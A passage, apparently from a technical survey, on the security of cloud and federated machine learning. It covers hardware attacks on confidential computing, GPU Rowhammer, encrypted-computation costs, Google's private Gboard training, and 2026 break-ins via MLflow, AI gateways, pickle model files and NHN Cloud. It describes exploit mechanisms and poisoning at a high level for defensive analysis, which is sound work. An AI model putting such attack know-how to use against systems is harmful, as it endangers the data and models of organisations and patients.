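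A fix would be difficult in any case because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. AMD has shown some flexibility when updates were possible. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a flaw that requires physical access, even though AMD considers that flaw out of scope too.

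The manufacturers' reply is reasonable for a customer that trusts its provider and worries about hackers or other tenants, because a data centre has locks and guards. Intel adds that a platform's owner can use certificates to show customers which machines it controls. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check a machine's location or accept only processors from an approved list. These checks should stop an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home and then poses as a cloud provider.

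A location check does little for a hospital that is worried about the provider. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the hypervisor, so the check only confirms that the machine is in the provider's hands. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that attackers with physical access are exactly the ones secure enclaves are supposed to stop. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention physical access through contractors, tampering during delivery and compulsion by law enforcement. Their interposer takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

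Even so, protected hardware makes spying harder. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can read a customer's memory remotely if the server lacks this protection. A bus attack on protected hardware requires someone to open the server and leave equipment behind, which a colleague might find. This is useful protection against one curious employee, but much weaker against a provider that has decided, or been ordered, to read customers' data.

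### Attacks that run in software

Researchers have also broken into protected hardware without touching the memory wires, so the reply about physical access does not apply to these attacks. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP by a team at ETH Zurich. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware (BIOS) and an attached device, such as the graphics card that a machine learning server usually has.

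When an AMD server starts, a security processor fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how researchers diverted some of these writes to the graphics card, so start-up finished normally while part of the real table stayed empty. They could then read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious machine's attestation reports described a harmless one. The researchers tested only one processor but suspect that two older generations are also vulnerable.

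The Skyfall attack, published in the same week of November 2026, requires only control of the hypervisor. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor leaves traces of a protected machine's data in its cache, where the host can recover them. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key this way. They had altered the test machine to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could pause it with an existing technique.

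AMD has acted on both. According to The Hacker News, AMD listed fixes dated August 12 and planned further firmware for server makers in November and December. A customer can refuse to release its key to a machine whose report shows old firmware, but no update will fix the memory encryption.

Intel responded differently to a side-channel attack on TDX. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that programs can avoid the leak by following Intel's guidance, because the attack works only when a program's pattern of memory use depends on secret data. This leaves the work to customers, so a hospital that uses standard machine learning software would have to check whether every part of it follows the guidance.

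### Connections to the wrong machine

Attestation can fail even when nobody forges a report. In step 5, the hospital assumes that its connection ends at the machine described in the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that challenges this assumption. An attacker with a compromised machine can divert the connection to it. The hospital then checks a genuine report from a genuine machine but encrypts its key for the attacker's machine.

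The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a high severity rating. SC Media names two affected products, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast from Edgeless Systems. It attributes the problem to a protocol that verifies which software is running but not where the server is. Checking the location could therefore help if the customer trusts whoever runs the machines there.

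### Bit flips in graphics memory

Other customers who run programs on the same graphics processor can also threaten a model. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another customer. If a model stores the parameter 0.5 as a standard 16-bit number, flipping a single bit, the highest in its exponent, turns it into 32,768.

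*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. It produced up to eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction. The company said the risk depends on the memory, the platform and its settings, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. Error correction slows machine learning by up to 10%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

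TechSpot describes later attacks that went beyond damaging models and gave a program access to all the memory of both the graphics processor and the main processor. GPUThor, which became public around the start of September 2026, then defeated error correction, the defence NVIDIA had recommended. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, with error correction on, the attack gave an ordinary program full control of the computer on four models of workstation card. NVIDIA's error correction repairs one flipped bit and detects two, according to CyberInsider, so an attacker who flips more at once may get past it.

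All four cards use GDDR6 memory and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The H100 and B200 in the speed tests use a different kind of memory, so these results do not show that those two are vulnerable. The attack's main requirement is a hostile program on the same card, which a customer with a graphics processor to itself avoids.

### What encrypted computation costs

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation avoid all these hardware attacks on the provider's side, because the provider's machines never hold the data in readable form. The measurements below date from 2022 to 2024, and newer systems are probably faster.

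*THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) ran BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, entirely under homomorphic encryption. Processing one text of 128 tokens took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. The customer only sends an encrypted text and receives an encrypted answer, so the network connection matters little.

Protocols in which the customer and the provider compute together send far more data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined homomorphic encryption with two-party computation in *BOLT*. For the same model and length of text, the two sides exchanged about 26 gigabytes, compared with 281 gigabytes for an earlier system. Sending 26 gigabytes takes about three and a half minutes at one gigabit per second.

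Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger model, LLaMA-7B, in *PUMA*. They divided the computation among three computers whose operators must follow the protocol and not collude. Producing one token took about five minutes, so a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours at that speed.

Training is harder because it repeats the calculation for many examples. Keller and Sun (2022), in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, used multi-party computation to train a small network on handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours. Watson, Wagh and Popa (2022), in *Piranha*, ran such protocols on graphics processors and trained VGG, an image network from 2014, in a little over a day.

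In *HETAL*, Lee and colleagues (2023) used homomorphic encryption to train only the last layer of a model. The customer runs an existing public model on its own computer to turn each example into a list of numbers, then encrypts the lists and sends them to the provider. Training the last layer on the encrypted lists took between 9 and 57 minutes on five datasets.

| Approach | What the customer has to trust | Measured cost | Largest model in these tests |
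|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's manufacturer, up-to-date firmware, and everyone with physical access to the server | Inference: about 1–3% slower when well tuned, up to 39% in unpatched software. Training: 10–24% slower | Inference: 397 billion parameters. Training: about 43 billion |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption, and the provider to do the right calculation | Inference: ten minutes for 128 tokens. Training: up to an hour for one layer | Inference: 110 million parameters. Training: the last layer only |
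| Multi-party computation | That the parties do not collude and, in most of these tests, that they follow the protocol | Inference: five minutes per token with three parties, or 26 gigabytes per text with two. Training: over a day | Inference: 7 billion parameters. Training: VGG |

Given these overheads, protected hardware is the only practical choice of the three for a chatbot. A hospital that does not trust the provider could reasonably choose encrypted computation for a model that predicts readmissions. The model may be no larger than the small networks that researchers have trained under encryption, and staff could wait a few minutes for a score.

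## What deployed federated systems use

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, is the best-documented federated system in everyday use. Google has published Gboard's training settings for years, and in September 2026 it described moving the training into protected hardware. Apple, hospitals and banks have published less.

### Google's keyboard until 2023

Gboard's language models suggest the next word and correct typing. Phones train them only when idle, for example while charging, so the server can't pick phones uniformly at random. The usual accounting for differential privacy requires such random selection. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used DP-FTRL instead in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. Each phone clips its update, and the server adds noise to the running total of updates. The privacy guarantee depends on how many rounds a phone can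 join and how many rounds pass between them. A timer keeps each phone out of training for two to six days after it takes part.

Google reports privacy as ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Smaller values again mean more privacy, and a procedure with a given ρ also satisfies the usual definition with

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty models, with at least 6,500 phones in each round. These are some of the models that suggest the next word:

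| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds one phone joined | ρ | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | No |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | No |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | No |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,750 | 4 | 0.52 | Yes |
| English, US | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | No |
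| English, US | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |

Portugal's model had the weakest privacy guarantee despite the shortest training, because in a small population the same phones rejoin training sooner. Xu and colleagues also report ε values between 5.1 and 9.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the models that correct typing.

The second American model had a low ρ because its timer was three times as long and it needed half as many rounds, not because of secure aggregation. Only two of the language models used secure aggregation, which Xu and colleagues found "notably slower".

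For the other language models, the server received each phone's update separately. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, say that Google's service combined the updates immediately and did not log them or let anyone see them. Google enforced this with access controls, code review and a rule that sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, but phone owners could not verify any of this themselves.

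### Moving the training into protected hardware

Secure aggregation never became Google's standard answer to this problem. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, explain that phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, proposed trusted execution environments instead. Google first used them for statistics, such as finding new words that people type in Gboard, which Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that Gboard now trains models this way too:

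1. Google publishes the training program, and hashes of the software that will run it, in a public log.
2. The phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and ties the data to that program.
3. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to machines running the approved software.
4. Those machines train the model, add the noise and release only the protected results.

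Phones now upload the training data, which for a keyboard is typed text, instead of model updates. The older definition of federated learning required raw data to stay with the client. In 2024, Google's engineers proposed a new definition that requires clients to control which programs can use their data, wherever those programs run.

The change made training faster and more private. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed in 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It can also spread the work evenly across phones. Training an English model for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each takes 32.5 million contributions, so with 11.8 million uploads, no phone has to contribute more than three times. In the old system, one phone could have contributed eight times.

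Google then tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected stayed about the same, while ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Daly, Xiao and colleagues call this a privacy budget three times smaller. By the formula above, ε fell proportionally less, from about 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Outsiders can now read the program and check how it adds noise, which they could not do before. But the privacy of the typed text depends on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, both of which researchers broke again in 2026. A break in the old system's server would have exposed updates, whereas a break in the new one could expose the text. Decryption keys expire, which limits how long old uploads stay at risk. Physical attacks are also relevant, because Google runs the data centre.

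Gascón and Raykova describe a way to reduce this dependence. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server can decrypt only the noisy total, so individual values stay hidden even if the hardware fails. Google is introducing this method for statistics about Android's safety features. The method computes sums, so it can't yet replace a program that trains on raw text.

### Apple's assistant

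Apple has used federated learning to choose which app should answer a spoken request, such as one to play music. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes how each device trains on its own records, then adds noise to the update and encrypts it before sending it. In a two-week test on about 15 million devices, users had to choose between apps 15.6% less often with the new model.

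Apple's privacy settings are harder to judge than Google's. Ji and colleagues give ε = 2 for their simulations but no value for the live training. The published text also has the words "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" where the number of devices with usable data should be. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying system, but neither paper is recent enough to show what Apple runs in 2026.

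### Hospitals and banks

*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes a model that eight German university hospitals trained on real heart scans. They used a variant of federated averaging, with a server behind a firewall at Heidelberg University. Connections were encrypted, and hospitals needed a password and an approved network address. These measures keep outsiders out, but they don't hide a hospital's update from the server or stop a hacked hospital from sending a bad one.

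Newer health platforms focus on controlling who may run what. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that connected sites in Britain and Thailand through a server in Amazon's cloud, using only synthetic chest X-rays. Each site decides whether to join each project, and since a release in September 2026, FLIP's central administrators can no longer record that approval on a site's behalf. The platform was under active development at the time of that release.

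The Cancer AI Alliance, which links four American cancer centres, uses real patients' records with identifying details removed. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, said in March that the centres were still testing the platform with eight pilot projects.

Banks seem to be further behind. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from J.P. Morgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada, but it simulates five banks with synthetic payments. It assumes honest participants and does not test poisoning. Differential privacy lowered the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed fraud and false alarms, from 0.920 to 0.879 at ε = 10 and to 0.791 at ε = 1. The payment network Swift ran trials with 13 institutions, also on synthetic data, according to Fintech News Singapore. It planned a second phase with real transactions.

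### How many health projects reach real use

Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 107 federated learning studies in health care, of which ten (9%) reported real deployment across clinical sites. Two other systematic reviews also suggest that deployment is limited, though neither gives a comparable percentage. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* covers 38 studies and describes the move into clinical practice as limited. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* covers 17 studies on mental health, many of them software simulations or short pilots.

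The 9% is a share of published studies, so it could be too high or too low for projects overall. Hospitals that use a system routinely may never publish a paper about it, and failed projects often go unpublished too.

A federated system can be deployed at many sites but trained at only a few. Garcia-Dias and colleagues point out that a German radiology network installed its software at all 38 university clinics, but its published federated training used only 582 scans from six of them. A brain tumour project that trained across 71 sites is the clear exception.

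### What the software offers

Developers who build a federated system often start from an existing platform. Chen and colleagues compared the features of 14 of them in March 2026:

| Platform | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation | Other privacy techniques | Robust aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Federated (Google) | Yes | – | – | – |
| FLUTE (Microsoft) | Yes | – | – | – |
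| FATE (WeBank) | – | Yes | Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation | – |
| IBM FL | Yes | Yes | Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation | Krum |
| MindSpore FL (Huawei) | Yes | Yes | Multi-party computation, trusted hardware | – |
| PySyft (OpenMined) | Yes | – | Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation | – |
| FedLearner (ByteDance) | – | – | Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation | – |
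| FederatedScope (Alibaba; printed as "FedScope") | Yes | – | Homomorphic encryption | Krum, Bulyan and others |
| PaddleFL (Baidu) | Yes | Yes | Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation | – |
| FedScale | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| FedML | Yes | Yes | Multi-party computation | – |
| FedLab | Yes | – | – | – |
| PFLlib | Yes | – | – | – |
| Flower | Yes | Yes | – | Krum, Bulyan |

All 14 list at least one privacy technique, but only three list a robust aggregation rule. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of these rules, the computation they require and the extra infrastructure they can need.

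The table lists features that the software offers, but users may not turn them on. For example, a hospital could run IBM FL with a plain average and no noise. The table also omits NVIDIA FLARE, which FLIP supports and which Roth and colleagues used. Some of the software it does list is of little use for a new system. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that nobody had changed the code of FATE or FedML in the year to September 2026, that PySyft had dropped federated learning by 2025, and that TensorFlow Federated's documentation rules out production use.

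### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners cover machine learning in general, so they offer only indirect evidence about federated systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. A study of 72 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), found that they had little awareness of such threats because their priority was getting the product to work.

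*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and the defences they used. Organisations' defences depended on whether they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. An organisation that can't detect attacks may therefore see no reason to defend itself.

None of these samples gives a reliable attack rate. Participants volunteered, so people already interested in security may be overrepresented, and companies that have suffered an attack have reasons not to disclose it.

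### Why so few systems defend against poisoning

One explanation is that the risk is small. Chen and colleagues found poisoning much less dependable under realistic conditions, and Gboard's size makes it harder still. If an attacker hijacked 1,000 phones in a population of 10 million, a round of 6,500 phones would include fewer than one of them on average. In Portugal's smaller population, a round would include about eight, or 0.12% of the total. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues report that Google also requires a token that helps its server reject botnets.

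Clipping limits each phone's influence on the model, but in the design that Xu and colleagues describe, the phone clips its own update, so a hijacked phone could skip that step. The new system should prevent this because the server does the clipping. A hijacked phone can still falsify typed text, but it can't send an arbitrary update. The training program can also examine individual contributions, so secure aggregation no longer rules out a robust aggregation rule, though Daly, Xiao and colleagues do not mention using one.

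The other explanation is that nobody is looking, and the evidence for this is at least as good. Google's live tests measured typing speed and corrections, so they could miss a backdoor. Its old service discarded individual updates, which protects privacy but means investigators cannot examine them later. The bank study assumed honest participants, and many organisations told interviewers that they could not detect attacks.

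The risk of general damage is probably small for a keyboard with millions of users. This does not hold for eight hospitals, because each has far more influence on the model and contracts do not deter an intruder. In both settings, the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence about the risk of backdoors. An operator could provide better evidence by planting a harmless backdoor in a test copy of its system and publishing whether its staff noticed.

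## Break-ins and disclosed flaws in cloud machine learning

In publicly known break-ins, attackers mostly got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as a server with no password, and usually took keys and computing power. Security researchers have also demonstrated real flaws that could let an attacker steal or replace models, but these demonstrations don't show that anyone has exploited the flaws.

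### Storage and tracking servers

In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private files while sharing training data for image recognition. The training data was meant to be public, but the link they published gave access to the whole storage account. The private files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let visitors change files, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the models stored there. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it and said no customer data was exposed.

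A more recent flaw, in MLflow, gave attackers credentials that no one had published by mistake. MLflow is free software that teams use to track training runs and store the resulting models. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports more than 60 million downloads a month. By default, the MLflow server let anyone who could reach it use its webhook functions without logging in. A webhook is a message that a server sends to a chosen web address when something happens, such as the arrival of a new model version. An outsider could use these functions to make the server contact an address inside the cloud and pass back the reply.

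One such address belongs to the metadata service, which gives a rented machine its credentials for other cloud services. If a hospital's MLflow server has permission to read stored patient records, a thief with the server's credentials may be able to read those records too.

The security company WatchTowr says attackers began stealing credentials this way within hours of the flaw being numbered CVE-2026-64849. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record, dates from 17 August and rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities two days later. Neither SecurityWeek nor the official record names a victim or says what the attackers did with the credentials.

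MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.15.0. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-39649* (2026) describes a similar, earlier webhook flaw from May that only a logged-in user could exploit. MLflow's developers had added a check in version 3.10.0, but it covered only the address a user entered, not the address the request finally reached.

### AI gateways

In August, Microsoft (2026) described three intrusions into other software that organisations use to run AI. It did not name the victims.

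The first target was LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from an organisation's applications to model providers such as OpenAI and holds the keys to the organisation's accounts with them. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers got in through the gateway. They probably combined two flaws, one that let logged-in users run commands and another that could let them bypass the login. They copied the keys, read the gateway's database and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency, removing rival miners' scheduled tasks.

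The second was RAGFlow, which lets a language model answer questions from an organisation's documents. The attackers altered the program to send them every provider key an administrator entered from then on. Replacing the stolen keys would not have helped while the altered code was running, because that code would have captured the new keys too. Microsoft could not tell which flaw the attackers had used.

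The third was Kestra, which runs automated sequences of tasks, such as retraining a model every night. The attackers probably bypassed the login through a flaw, CVE-2026-49869, and created their own sequence. This gave them access to secrets from other containers (isolated environments in which programs run) on the same machine. They also installed a miner.

RAGFlow handles an organisation's documents and LiteLLM handles its users' questions, but Microsoft does not report that the attackers took either. The attackers may not have wanted this data, or they may have copied it without leaving a trace in the records Microsoft examined.

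### Model files

Developers often store models in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog described a model on Hugging Face containing code that gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it. JFrog's researchers let the code connect from a decoy machine but received no commands before the connection closed. The uploader may have been another researcher running a test.

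A hospital that only loads its own models could still have run such a file because of a flaw in Vertex AI, Google's service for training and hosting models. *Pickle in the Middle*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, explains how the team found the flaw. When a customer uploaded a model, Google's programming library first copied it to a storage area called a bucket. Unless the customer named a bucket, the library used a predictable name. It checked whether a bucket with this name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker could therefore create the bucket first and receive the customer's model.

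In Unit 42's demonstration, a program automatically replaced the model with a malicious file 1.4 seconds after the upload. Google's service read the replacement about a second later, and the customer saw nothing unusual. Once deployed, the file sent the researchers credentials from Google's hosting system. These credentials let them list the customer's database tables and read other models hosted in the same Google-run project, including a complete one with its parameters.

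The attack worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region and the customer had not specified another bucket. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the attack. Google made the default bucket names unpredictable on 31 March and added an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. Customers have to install the new version themselves. When The Hacker News published its story in June, neither Unit 42 nor Google had listed a CVE number, so a customer who relied on the CVE catalogue could have missed the update.

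Google had already fixed the same kind of weakness elsewhere in the library. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe CVE-2026-2473, a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments that Google disclosed on 20 February. An outsider who created buckets with predictable names could run code in another customer's environment, steal models and poison them. Google does not say whether anyone did. It had fixed Experiments in version 1.133.0, but model uploads were still vulnerable in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. Unit 42 reported the upload flaw 13 days after the bulletin on the Experiments flaw.

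### A breached hypervisor in South Korea

Attackers broke into NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, and reached the hypervisor, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. NHN disclosed the intrusion on 6 December 2026. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* carries a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV on the company's notice. The first attempt came early on 29 November at NHN's data centre in Gwangju. The attackers exploited flaws in NVIDIA's graphics drivers. Drivers let other programs use a piece of hardware, and they have deep access to the computer. Eastmoney's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) reports that the attackers first entered an internal container environment and reached the hypervisor from there.

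Some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside machines. According to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*, NHN said the content of services on those servers had been exposed, but that it had not confirmed any leak of personal information. The web address of Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*, attributes a stronger claim to the company, "no data stolen". The more cautious version is safer to rely on, because NHN had not finished investigating. Control of the hypervisor would normally have let the attackers read customers' records and models in memory, but these accounts contain no information on whether they did.

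NHN has not said which driver flaws the attackers used. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) lists five serious ones that became public on 30 September. If the attackers used one of these, NHN would have had two months to install the fix. The drivers may not have been the only weakness, because NHN also disabled part of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believes had leaked. It blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used and reported the intrusion to South Korea's internet security agency.

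The public accounts do not say whether the attackers had rented a machine from NHN, so it is unclear whether a customer with exclusive use of a graphics processor would have been safe.

### What attackers took or could have taken

The table groups the cases by their main weak point. A dash means that the accounts mention no such result.

| Weak point | Case | Did attackers use it? | Data | Model | Computing power |
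|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Microsoft's storage link, 2023 | None known | 38 terabytes of private files exposed | Outsiders could have altered stored models | – |
| Missing login | MLflow, 2026 | Yes | Cloud credentials stolen | Depends on the credentials | Depends on the credentials |
| Missing or bypassed login | LiteLLM, 2026 | Yes | Provider keys and database records stolen | – | Mining |
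| Bypassed login | Kestra, 2026 | Yes | Secrets from other containers exposed | – | Mining |
| Exposed application, exact flaw unknown | RAGFlow, 2026 | Yes | New provider keys intercepted | – | – |
| Unsafe model file | Hugging Face model, 2024 | Live file, no known victim | Files on the user's machine at risk | – | Remote control of the machine |
| Unsafe model file and unchecked bucket | Vertex AI uploads, 2026 | Demonstrated only | Names of database tables | Model replaced; other models readable | Code ran on the hosting system |
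| Unchecked bucket | Vertex AI Experiments, 2026 | Google does not say | – | Theft and poisoning possible | Outsiders could run code |
| Shared hardware | NHN Cloud, 2026 | Yes | Content of some customers' services exposed | Not disclosed | Malware on hypervisors |

Attackers went after keys or other secrets in four of the five confirmed intrusions. No account of the five intrusions mentions a stolen or poisoned model, although the stolen cloud credentials could have allowed either. A stolen provider key also lets a thief use a commercial model at the victim's expense.

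### Controls that would have helped

Keeping these servers off the public internet would probably have stopped the attacks on MLflow, LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out of MLflow's webhooks, but the attackers probably bypassed the login on Kestra and perhaps on LiteLLM. In 2023, most ready-made packages of TorchServe, a program that hosts models, accepted management commands from outside by default, and flaws let anyone who could send such commands run code. Google Cloud's hosted service used the same software, but Google Cloud says its customers were unaffected because the service did not expose the management functions.

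Quick updates are also necessary, but they can come too late. CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to update MLflow, but the attacks had begun within hours. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises LiteLLM users to install version 1.84.0 or later and to check that no other program keeps them on an older version.

Installing every new version as soon as it is released is risky, because attackers also planted a backdoor in a LiteLLM package in 2026. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs says LiteLLM was attractive because it is popular and sits close to valuable secrets (Assured Intelligence, 2026). A customer could install urgent security updates immediately and wait a few days before installing routine ones, in case somebody finds malicious code in them.

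Narrow permissions limit the damage an attacker who gets in can do. Credentials stolen from an MLflow server are much less useful if they open only one folder. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit, and keeping providers' keys in a separate secret store. Its own researchers' storage link in 2023 should have given read-only access to one folder and expired soon afterwards, but it was valid until 2051.

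A server should also be allowed to contact only the outside services it needs. This restriction could have stopped the altered RAGFlow program from sending keys to the attackers, and the miners from reaching their operators. It would have helped less against the later stage of the Kestra attack, in which the attackers used Kestra itself to store what they had collected.

Model files need separate controls. Safetensors, a format that stores only a model's numbers and their descriptions, would have prevented the Hugging Face file from running code. It would also have stopped the code in Unit 42's replacement model if the hosting system had refused pickle files. But an attacker could still have swapped in a model with a backdoor in its parameters. The customer could catch such a swap by signing the model before uploading it and having the hosting system check the signature. Because the customer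 is the model's author here, a valid signature would be enough to show that nobody had swapped the file. The customer could also have avoided the upload flaw by naming its own bucket.

NHN's customers could do much less, since the provider maintains the drivers on its servers. A trusted execution environment could have shielded their data from the hijacked hypervisor, but not reliably, given the laboratory attacks on such hardware. Customers can also keep their own network logs. NHN asked them to search their logs from 29 November onward for contact with the attackers' addresses.

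### Attacks on federated learning that leave little trace

None of these cases involved gradient inversion or poisoned federated updates. They are only a selection, so there may be other public cases that did. Even a thorough search that found none would be weak evidence that these attacks do not happen.

A server's operator can copy clients' updates and run gradient inversion on another computer without leaving anything unusual in the clients' logs. Poisoned updates can look like updates from honest clients, and often nobody keeps them for investigators to examine. A backdoor might produce only a few wrong predictions, which a hospital could easily take for ordinary mistakes. Cryptocurrency miners and stolen provider keys are easier to notice, because a miner takes up processor time and contacts a mining pool, and someone using a stolen key can run up a large bill.

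An absence of cases would be better evidence against crude sabotage, which routine tests should reveal, than against subtler attacks. But few federated systems are in use, so attackers have few targets. They may also have easier options. Someone who steals the credentials for a hospital's storage can read the patient records without having to rebuild them from a model update.

### Who discloses break-ins, and why

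Victims do not always disclose the attacks they notice. In 2024, KT, South Korea's second-largest mobile carrier, discovered malware on 43 of its servers and concealed the infections, according to a government-led investigation described in *Investigation shows KT concealed malware infections, security failures leading to hacking breach* (Dissent, 2025). The infections became public in November 2025, after a separate data theft prompted an investigation. KT's case did not involve machine learning, but a company that hosts models has the same reasons to stay silent.

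Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Microsoft follows its account of the three gateway intrusions with a list of what its Defender products can detect, and Unit 42 ends its report by promoting Palo Alto Networks' services. These companies benefit when threats sound serious, but others have confirmed some of what they report. Google accepted Unit 42's finding and fixed the flaw, and CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting MLflow. The details of the gateway intrusions come only from Microsoft.

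The companies also see only part of what happens. Microsoft reconstructed the intrusions from activity records on the affected machines, so it could easily miss an attack on a computer that does not send it them. Known mining software is also easier to recognise than the quiet copying of a dataset. The table may therefore list many thefts of keys and computing power partly because security software is good at finding them.

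The number of published flaws is an equally poor measure of how security is changing. Unit 42 used a language model to search Google's code and says work that once took days now goes much faster. If other researchers do the same, the number of disclosed flaws could rise even while the software becomes safer.

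## Which defences the systematic reviews found tested

After a break-in, investigators can often tell which control was missing, but seldom whether another defence would have stopped the attack. To find that out, customers depend on published tests, and systematic reviews are one way to find them. Reviewers decide in advance where to search and which papers to accept, then report how many they rejected at each step. Most of the reviews below use PRISMA, a reporting standard that includes a diagram of those steps.

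### A search for attacks and defences in the cloud

In *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud*, Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first systematic review of the security of cloud-hosted models. They looked for known attacks on models that a third party trains or hosts, and for defences against those attacks.

They searched the ACM, IEEE, ScienceDirect and USENIX collections, the preprint server arXiv, three machine learning conferences and a journal. Their search terms combined attacks, such as "backdoor" and "model stealing", with words such as "cloud computing" and "third party". They set no earliest date, searched for the last time in June 2020 and followed citations through Google Scholar. The selection went like this:

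1. The search found 4,384 articles.
2. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 384.
3. Another 230 did not meet the inclusion criteria, which left 154.
4. Of these, 123 did not discuss attacks or defences for models hosted by a third party, which left 31.

Nineteen of the 31 papers present only attacks, six only defences and six both. At least two reviewers screened every article. About a quarter of the final papers had not been peer reviewed.

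The reviewers did not apply their rules consistently. They excluded a federated defence against altered inputs because its researchers simulated it on one computer instead of using a third party's service. But they included *BadNets*, in which the researchers played the dishonest provider, and a Trojan attack built in a Linux sandbox. Partly because of that exclusion, the review's table of defences contains nothing designed for federated learning.

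### Twelve papers with a defence

The table below follows Qayyum and colleagues' table, including the threat they matched to each defence. "Adversarial inputs" are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a trained model, and "inversion" means learning about training data from a model's outputs.

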